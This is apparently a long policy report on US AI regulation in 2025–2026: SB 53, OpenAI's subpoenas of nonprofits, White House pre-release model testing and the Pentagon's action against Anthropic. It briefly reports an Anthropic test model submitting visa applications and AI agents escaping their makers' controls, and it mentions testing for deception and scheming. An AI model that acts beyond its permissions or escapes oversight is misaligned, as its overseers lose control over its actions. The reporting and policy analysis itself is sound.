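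## How nonprofits and researchers answered, and whether the accusation holds

Dario Amodei had an obvious interest in rejecting the charge of regulatory capture, so his statement could not settle it. Nonprofits, academics and independent writers with no money in an AI company also responded to the charge in 2025. That same year, OpenAI was using a lawsuit to find out who funded some of those nonprofits. The best test of the charge is probably SB 53, the California safety law that Anthropic endorsed, because its text shows who has to do what.

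### The rebuttals of 2025

That October, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told TechCrunch that David Sacks was worried about a growing movement to hold AI companies accountable. Gizmodo wrote the same month that Sacks's comments on regulatory capture "should ring entirely hollow". Both are judgments of Sacks and don't show who gains from safety rules, a question some other arguments address better.

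Most large AI companies fight these rules. On October 10, four days before Sacks's post, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken SB 53 (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). Companies rarely lobby against a rule they expect to profit from. Their opposition is good evidence that the rules don't favour large developers as a group, but Sacks had accused one developer in particular.

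Supporters of the state bills also kept pointing out that small firms are exempt. In June 2025 the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said New York's RAISE Act would "be an eviction notice" for the state's AI start-ups. The bill's authors replied that it applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models, as Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reports. Few start-ups have spent that much.

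The worries are also older than the companies that supposedly profit from them. MIRI was founded in 2000 and FLI in 2014, and Sneha Revanur launched Encode at 15, a year before Anthropic was founded. Anthropic therefore did not invent the fear, though it could still exploit it.

Finally, advocates often attack the AI companies, including Anthropic. Mark Brakel of FLI has criticised the companies for their lobbying and named Anthropic as one of them. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* argued that the California law Anthropic had backed was too weak to be a federal standard, a claim that a front for Anthropic would have had little reason to publish. ARI wanted any federal version to let an agency adjust which developers it covers and which incidents they must report.

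### OpenAI's subpoenas

Calvin's complaint on October 10 was mainly about a subpoena from OpenAI, which a sheriff's deputy had brought to his home at dinner time in August. Encode received one too. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure its nonprofit, and Encode had filed an amicus brief (a submission from an outsider to the case) supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI suspected that Musk or another rival was secretly backing its critics.

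Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces all nine of OpenAI's requests to Encode. In several, OpenAI asked about any part Musk had in founding Encode, any donations from him, and any coordination with him, Meta or FLI. In others, it asked much more broadly for the name of every Encode funder, with amounts and dates, everything Encode held on OpenAI's governance, and all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". The legislature was still debating the bill at the time.

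At least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was The Midas Project, a small watchdog group. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, also received a subpoena at his home in Oklahoma. Johnston later said OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee and congressional office the group had spoken to, Futurism reports.

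OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas as a routine step in litigation. He wrote that Encode had joined the dispute on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with a competitor. He described the demand for "all" documents on SB 53 as standard opening language that lawyers on both sides then narrow. According to The Decoder, Kwon said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered "comments for harmonization with other standards". In an earlier Decoder report, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the groups kept dodging the question of "who is really funding them".

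Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have said "man I wish". Calvin conceded that a subpoena might have been in good faith if it had gone to Encode's office and asked only about Musk. Encode refused to hand over its private communications, and Calvin said OpenAI never answered Encode's objection.

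Outsiders mostly took the nonprofits' side. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, pointed out that most people in AI safety already distrusted OpenAI's restructuring, so Encode's brief could be explained without any involvement by Musk. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, noted that Encode's brief included funding information and that at least three of the other subpoenaed groups had filed no brief. The groups had all campaigned against the restructuring. Page had worked with several of them, so he was not neutral. The journalist Timothy Lee said that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving like this, though he thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

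Kwon's defence is reasonable for the requests about Musk but poor for the one about SB 53. The public has a legitimate interest in knowing who pays for lobbying, and American charities generally don't have to publish their donors' names. But a demand made in an unrelated lawsuit, by a company the bill would regulate, is a bad way to serve that interest, and it burdens a three-person nonprofit with high legal fees and a lot of worry. Goldman cites earlier reporting that OpenAI had offered little evidence for its suspicion.

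OpenAI's theory is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's. Sacks thought the safety movement served Anthropic, while OpenAI suspected it served Musk, who had publicly endorsed Sacks's attack. Both assumed that some business must be behind the advocates. Calvin said OpenAI seemed unable to believe that Encode's staff "just, like, actually care about this".

### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which sorts companies by two thresholds. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The revenue figure includes affiliates, so a parent company cannot stay under that threshold by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

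Every frontier developer has some duties:

- It must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving such facts as the release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses.
- It must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.
- It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, or punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

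Large frontier developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They have to follow it and review it every year. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. Only these large developers face the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

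The law does not set a required level of safety for models. A developer decides what risk is acceptable and then has to do what it committed to.

### Who backed it and who fought it

Encode sponsored the bill with two other nonprofits, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators two weeks before the signing, lists more than 50 supporters, of which Anthropic is the only major AI developer. The others include FLI, The Midas Project, California's labour federation, an ironworkers' union, several parents' groups and the University of California. The ironworkers' union, for example, would not obviously benefit if Claude gained market share.

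A few small companies also supported the bill, including Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant. Elicit's support is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company grew out of a nonprofit with close ties to the safety movement.

The registered opponents were mostly business groups. Despite Kwon's statement about not opposing the bill, OpenAI asked Newsom's office for a large exception. It wanted California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's AI code of practice. OpenAI had done both, but a new competitor probably would not have, so this exception would have favoured established developers more than anything Anthropic is known to have requested. The final law has a much narrower version, which lets the state accept federal incident-reporting rules if they are at least as strict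 as its own.

The committee's analysis includes a complaint from three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta. They objected that the bill covered large developers "to the exclusion of other developers" whose models might be just as dangerous, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. These groups wanted the state to look harder at small developers, while Anthropic, the company accused of crushing start-ups, wrote a letter praising the bill for sparing smaller companies. By Yandle's test, these details count against the accusation.

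The trade groups may have been sincere. They were quoting the expert report that Newsom had commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, because a small firm can build a risky model and a huge firm may only be trying AI out. The objection is sound on safety grounds, but awkward for anyone who wants both to protect start-ups and to catch every dangerous model.

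Opponents also got much of what they wanted. To meet their concerns, the bill's author dropped outside audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The Assembly then passed the bill 45 to 7, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). Industry did influence SB 53, but the companies resisting it seem to have changed it more than Anthropic, which supported it. Anthropic also benefits from the lower fines and the lack of outside audits.

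### What it costs three companies

A start-up with ten employees could come under SB 53 only by training a model with more than 10^26 operations. One Nvidia H200 chip running at 40% of its top speed would need about 70 million hours to do that, so 10,000 of them would take nearly ten months. *SB 53 FAQs*, a post by supporters of an earlier draft, puts the cost of such a training run in the high tens of millions of dollars. A start-up that builds its product on Claude or fine-tunes somebody else's model uses far less computing itself, so SB 53 should cost it nothing directly.

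A mid-sized laboratory that has crossed the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million has to produce a short report, set up an incident procedure and give staff the required notices. The report repeats facts that most developers publish anyway. The other two tasks might take 100 to 200 hours in the first year. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $20,000 to $40,000, less than 0.1 percent of the cost of training the model.

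Anthropic has the full set of duties. The only estimate of the hours needed to comply with a comparable law is rough. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute asked several language models to read a draft of New York's RAISE Act and estimate the work for a frontier developer. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Language models are not a reliable source for such numbers. But the draft also required regular outside audits, so complying with it would probably have taken more work than complying with SB 53.

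| | Ten-person start-up | Mid-sized lab | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains above 10^26 operations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue above $500 million | No | No | Yes |
| Rough first-year cost at $200 an hour | None | $20,000 to $40,000 | $210,000 to $560,000 |
| Maximum civil penalty | None | None | $1 million per violation |

Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $5 billion by August 2025, so even the top figure is only about 0.01% of it. The company told legislators that it already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so the extra cost was lower still.

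These numbers support Sacks's assumption that compliance costs weigh more on smaller companies. A laboratory that has just passed $500 million in revenue has the same duties as Anthropic, and $560,000 would be ten times as large a share of its revenue. But the costs are about 0.1% of revenue at most, and the companies paying them are not start-ups in any normal sense.

### What the accusers can still say

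The legislature could lower the law's thresholds to cover smaller companies. According to the law, those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and "additional legislation may be needed". Even if the thresholds stay the same, more firms will cross 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper. California's Department of Technology has to advise on the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can change them. An earlier draft gave that power to the attorney general.

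New York's regulators have more freedom because the RAISE Act lets them write rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). ARI wants a federal agency to be able to adjust coverage too. So the accusers are right that safety advocates want flexible thresholds, which could in time reach smaller companies. Anthropic, however, has proposed a federal standard that would apply only to established frontier developers, according to its statement on complying with SB 53. California's revenue threshold has so far gone up.

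The duties can also grow. Hashim wrote in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* in May 2026 that some people were already discussing accreditation for auditors, safety standards and mandatory outside evaluations in the states. Each of these would cost more than publishing a document.

**Customers may pass the rules on.** A bank that buys software might ask every AI supplier for a safety framework, whether or not the law requires one. Something similar happened in federal procurement, where resellers had to answer for models they had not trained. No case of this seems to have been documented under SB 53. A start-up using Claude could send the bank Anthropic's framework, but a small company that trains its own models would have a harder time.

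The best of these replies is that a company can gain from a rule its main competitors oppose, which economists call raising rivals' costs. If Anthropic already writes safety reports and a rival does not, a law that requires them costs the rival more. Anthropic came close to admitting this in its letter to the legislature. It warned that without SB 53 competition might push developers to cut back on safety, and said that the law would create "a level playing field". That is a good public reason for the law, but it also benefits Anthropic, so the opposition of OpenAI and the trade groups does not disprove the accusation.

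The benefit to Anthropic must be small, though, because complying is too easy to put its rivals at a real disadvantage. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were already publishing similar policies, and xAI has complied with a bare-bones document.

### Shared donors and staff

Accusers also point to Anthropic's ties to the nonprofits, and many of these ties are public record. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and FLI, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested in that round. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors to Open Philanthropy, which has funded much of the safety movement and now calls itself Coefficient Giving. One of its former chief executives works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

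The ties have since become more direct. ARI's president, Brad Carson, helped found the political network that received Anthropic's $40 million. The gift came after Sacks's accusation, so it cannot explain what ARI said in 2025, but it is a good reason to be more sceptical of what ARI says now. Some journalists have ties too. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, which covers Sacks's charge, opens with a disclosure that the author's fiancé works at Anthropic.

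A donor who has invested in Anthropic profits when the company does well, and so has a conflict of interest even if they plan to give the money away. Nonprofits that depend on such donors should disclose this whenever they comment on a bill Anthropic supports. Sriram Krishnan's worry about groupthink also has some merit. People who share funders, employers and friends tend to share estimates of the risk, and may not notice when those estimates are wrong.

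But the record does not show Anthropic directing the nonprofits. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, but groups in the same movement still fought OpenAI's restructuring. One of FLI's founders had invested in Anthropic, yet FLI proposed a moratorium that could stop Anthropic's work along with everyone else's. The ties most likely exist because a fairly small group of people became worried about AI before 2021, and some of them later started Anthropic while others gave money or joined nonprofits.

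### Motive and effect

The charge about motive fails against the nonprofits. They held these views before Anthropic existed, most of them want more than Anthropic does, and nobody has produced evidence that they are acting for a company. The charge is unproven against Anthropic, whose leaders seem to believe their warnings but also run a business that benefits from being known for them. Even Sacks has wavered on this. In March 2026 he said on his podcast that the company might be motivated by ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media watchdog. By August he was again calling its strategy "regulatory capture", Fortune reports.

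Judged by its effects, SB 53 is a bad example of regulatory capture. It costs start-ups nothing directly, costs mid-sized laboratories very little, and puts its heaviest duties on the company accused of designing it for its own benefit. The charge would be much more serious against a law that required developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. Sacks said in March that Anthropic wanted such a "permissioning regime" for models and chips. Newcomer, a start-up newsletter, describes a growing view in Silicon Valley that regulation would turn today's big developers into "government-anointed winners".

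Fortune replied to Sacks in August that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but it does not fully answer him, because regulated industries can thrive by keeping competitors out, as U.S. airlines once did. A licensing law for AI could have the same effect if applications took two years and only companies like Anthropic could afford to wait. Some advocates would accept that result because they want fewer companies building these systems anyway, but they should say so when they propose licensing.

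## Government testing of new AI models in 2026

In March 2026 David Sacks warned that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" for AI models. By late June the administration he advised had persuaded OpenAI to hold back the public launch of its newest model. The change began with an Anthropic model that was unusually good at hacking. Safety advocates mostly welcomed the government's new interest in testing, but many critics thought testing should be compulsory, and others objected that officials were keeping the rules secret.

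### The Mythos alarm

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, only the US government and a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and large technology companies could test it, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Mythos reportedly found flaws that human researchers had missed for decades in widely used computer systems. Defenders can use such a model to fix flaws, but an attacker with the same model needs only one that nobody has fixed.

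According to FLI, Trump voiced some support for an AI "kill switch" once the threat to the financial system became clear. On May 4 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee the testing of powerful models before release. In *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, called the idea "enormously encouraging". He argued that no single company should be free to release a system that could undermine national security, and he wanted a review "with real teeth". The working group was a much smaller step than the moratorium FLI had asked for a year earlier.

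Some free-market groups already worried about where this would lead. The James Madison Institute argued in May that if the White House vets models before release, it can extract concessions from companies that need its approval to earn revenue. It said the first concessions might serve the public, but later ones could restrict speech.

### The agreements of May 5

CAISI announced agreements on May 5 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none, because testers can't tell whether a model knows how to carry out an attack if it refuses to help. Evaluators from other agencies may take part. The agreements allow testing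 in classified settings but do not appear to let CAISI stop a release.

The centre's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued, but officials had renegotiated them to reflect the AI Action Plan and instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Relations with Anthropic were awkward even then. Officials had just removed CAISI director Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

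The Action Plan had already asked for such tests, and the centre had been doing them before the agreements. Axios called the agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier focus on speed, which is true of the tone. A bigger change came in June, when officials began to influence who could use a new model and when.

### The order of June 2

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI security on May 21, then called off the ceremony. He said he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. The lobbying firm BGR writes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that he rejected the draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns.

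The draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model. Axios describes the system as voluntary for companies, while The Next Web describes the testing as mandatory. On June 2, Trump signed a version in private with a 30-day window.

Most of the order is about defending computer systems. It tells agencies to protect their own networks, to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can find and fix software flaws together, and to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The provisions on testing are in section 3. In the text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the process has three steps:

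1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, on the basis of classified tests of the model's hacking abilities.
2. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
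3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the order come before release to the trusted partners, though many summaries, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, describe them as coming before public release. The order sets no timetable for public release and doesn't specify what happens if officials find something alarming.

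Hacking is the only ability that makes a model "covered". A model that could help someone build a biological weapon, or that deceived its developers, would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. CAISI could still test for these risks under its own agreements, but the order did not direct it to.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. J. Benton Heath pointed out in Just Security that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. But the disclaimer covers only that section, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

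JURIST reports that officials contrasted the order with Biden's policy, which they called top-down, and said that Trump worked "hand-in-hand" with industry. BGR thought a voluntary framework was a workable place to start. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order contained the basic structure of a workable oversight system but failed to make it mandatory.

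### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. The company said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone that day. OpenAI added that it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default but thought cooperating was the best route to a wider release, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

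The journalist Timothy Lee had wondered whether officials were singling out Anthropic or making policy for the whole industry. The case of GPT-5.6 convinced him that the policy was industry-wide, and he called his article *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). A writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The writer had argued when Trump signed the order that its "voluntary" programme was really an involuntary approval scheme, and now considered this proved.

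The liberal Center for American Progress published the longest version of the argument, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, who works on technology policy there. Conner conceded that no single step amounted to licensing, and that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. But he argued that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, so a "request" from the same government carried an implicit threat.

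The label fairly describes the effect. OpenAI wanted to release a model, officials asked it to wait, and it waited until they were satisfied. It is less clear how far the arrangement extends, because no company is known to have refused such a request. A real licence would have published criteria and a right to appeal, and OpenAI apparently had neither. That may be why some people in the industry were "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation" by the end of June, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

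### The framework nobody may read

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad They Won’t Show You* (2026) complained that the framework was more or less Biden's 2023 plan. The comparison is a little loose, since Biden's order, which was public, required developers to report the results of their own tests, whereas Trump's order invites them to hand over the models.

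Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, wrote on the group's behalf that frontier models should undergo rigorous testing for safety and security. But the group objected that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

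The government produced 132 pages fairly quickly, but they revealed little. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who received a copy, announced that officials had "very partly" revealed the framework (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Later in September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. The Information reported in early November that the government had refused, in a letter dated October 30, to release any of the remaining records despite that agreement (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

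The index attached to the letter is still informative. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists what the government held back:

- The framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31.
- A draft of the executive order from May 24, which the government gave as its record of the legal authority for the framework.
- 28 messages, nearly all of them emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access to a model.

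The messages run from June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited release, to September 17. Officials were therefore approving early users before they had finished the framework, and were still doing so long after GPT-5.6 launched. If the government's only legal basis is a draft of the order, it may be relying on companies' consent, which is weak grounds if the companies feel unable to refuse.

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn what American officials can detect. A list of companies with early access to a powerful hacking model would help anyone who wanted to steal the model. The government also argued that the names came from confidential customer lists, and that disclosing them could cause "grave damage" to national security. These reasons don't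 obviously apply to the basic rules, such as how long a review lasts or how a company can challenge the result.

Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare on October 13, that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for safety because Britain also has an institute that tests frontier models. If American companies had to keep new models from that institute, the official review would prevent an independent one.

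In his earlier article, Conner wrote that officials could abuse a secret process. Before an election, for example, they could approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and reject the Democratic National Committee without anyone knowing. There is no evidence that officials have done this. Conner wanted Congress to let presidents temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but only with public disclosure and court review.

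Conner's proposal shows that the demands for compulsory testing and for openness are compatible, but advocates could still put one ahead of the other. An advocate who thinks the next model might be catastrophic could prefer a secret review to none, while Protect Democracy could accept a weak review if the rules were public. In June, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in Transformer, which covers AI safety closely, agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models but called the arbitrary system the government had created the worst version of licensing.

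### The Super Intelligence Force meets

The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on October 15, where it adopted a charter and commissioned a report from PCAST, the science advisory council that Sacks co-chairs. The report is to address three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). These cover more dangers than the June order did, and the last is close to what advocates call loss of control.

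*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other problems. No new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting, so the warning is not backed by any new legal duty.

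At a panel on AI agents that had escaped their makers' controls, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argued that companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient." Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, with powers to investigate serious cases and more visibility into how companies use models internally. The last request matters because a review before release cannot catch a model that causes trouble while its developer is still testing it.

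### Compared with the filings of March 2025

The table compares these results with some of the main requests that safety groups and Anthropic made for the AI Action Plan.

| Request in March 2025 | Who made it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing, some of it classified | IAPS | Largely met, with the work split between CAISI and the NSA |
| Tests for deception, scheming and automated AI research | IAPS | Not in the June order; a report on "model control" is due |
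| Compulsory testing if evidence of severe risk emerges | Anthropic | No legal duty, but strong pressure to cooperate |
| Third-party security audits | Center for AI Policy | Not met |
| Mandatory incident reports within 72 hours | FLI | No general federal duty; a reporting system is planned |
| Licences from an independent regulator | ControlAI | The order disclaims licensing, but officials cleared GPT-5.6 |

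IAPS, which had asked for the least compulsion, got more of what it wanted than the other groups did. ControlAI had wanted a bipartisan regulator to decide when a company could release a model. For a few weeks in the summer, the government did in effect have this power, but the White House exercised it, under rules that outsiders cannot check.

### What changed the administration's mind

The models' abilities best explain the timing of the administration's action. Advocates had been making much the same case since before Trump took office, and the administration moved within weeks of the Mythos announcement. The models' abilities also explain the content of the June order. Advocates had warned about biological weapons and loss of control as well as cyberattacks, but the order covered only hacking, which Mythos had just shown it could do.

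Anthropic's role is harder to judge because it built the model, raised the alarm and decided who could see the evidence. An expert quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* said the leading companies had good reasons to raise alarms but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities", and concluded that the government needed to be able to check for itself. The alarm seems to have been justified. HSF Kramer cites news reports that banks rushed to fix flaws and that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. Anthropic chose not to sell the model widely, which probably made its warning more persuasive than another essay would have been.

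Companies took different positions on the review. OpenAI complied with it but objected to making it permanent. Concern about competitiveness helped shorten the review window from 90 days to 30.

The advocates contributed mostly earlier and indirectly. Their filings, along with those of some AI companies, had probably helped the AI Safety Institute survive in 2025. A year later the renamed centre had a trained staff, dozens of completed evaluations and agreements it could extend. The advocates may also have had help from conservatives, some of whom signed a letter on AI on May 18, three days before Trump was due to sign the first draft of the order. But the order that followed gave the central decision to the NSA, which would have existed without the advocates.

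## The government's two actions against Anthropic in 2026

The model testing that began in 2026 was voluntary, at least on paper, but the government twice used compulsory powers against Anthropic that year. In February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products because it would not let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two most advanced models, and the company shut both down for everyone.

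### The uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers got. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract.

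Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the negotiations. Dario Amodei told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

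On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Amodei didn't, Hegseth would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

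The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* said the company supported every lawful national security use apart from its two exceptions.

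### The Pentagon's reasons

Michael set out the case in a four-page memo on March 2, the day before Hegseth formally signed the designation. He gave five main reasons:

- Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the military more than the law does.
- It wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later traced this to a December meeting, where he said Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call them for permission to cross a red line.
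- It might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.
- It had become "increasingly hostile" in the press while the two sides were still negotiating.
- One of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. News reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

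The claim about disabling Claude did not hold up in the litigation. Once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down, or see what users ask it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the ban that he did not object to the operation.

The concern is stronger when applied to future models, because Anthropic trains every new version and the military cannot keep using an old one forever. A commander could reasonably worry that a company with strong moral views would train them into its models. But the same worry applies to any developer, and the Pentagon tests each version before using it.

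Amodei cited unpredictability as a reason to keep Claude away from autonomous weapons. At a hearing in May, two appeals court judges suggested that it could also justify excluding Claude altogether, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws that send challenges to different courts, so on March 9 Anthropic sued in both.

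| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a system |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit (a federal appeals court) |
| Ruling | Label set aside, August 27 | Label upheld 2–1, September 25 |
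| On free speech | Unlawful retaliation | No retaliation |

Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled against most of them in August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier. By then the Justice Department had backed away from Hegseth's post, telling the court that military contractors could use Claude for their other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

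The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the label, reasoning that financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of military purchasing during an active conflict. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the wider law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Under that reading, the company manipulates its product if it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks.

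Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", describe deceptive acts, and that Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, and George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

The rulings interpret the two laws compatibly, and the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one, but they conflict on the government's motive. Lin emphasised that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. But Hegseth's deadline expired on the day of the punishment, so the timing fits equally well with the D.C. Circuit's explanation that a contract negotiation had failed.

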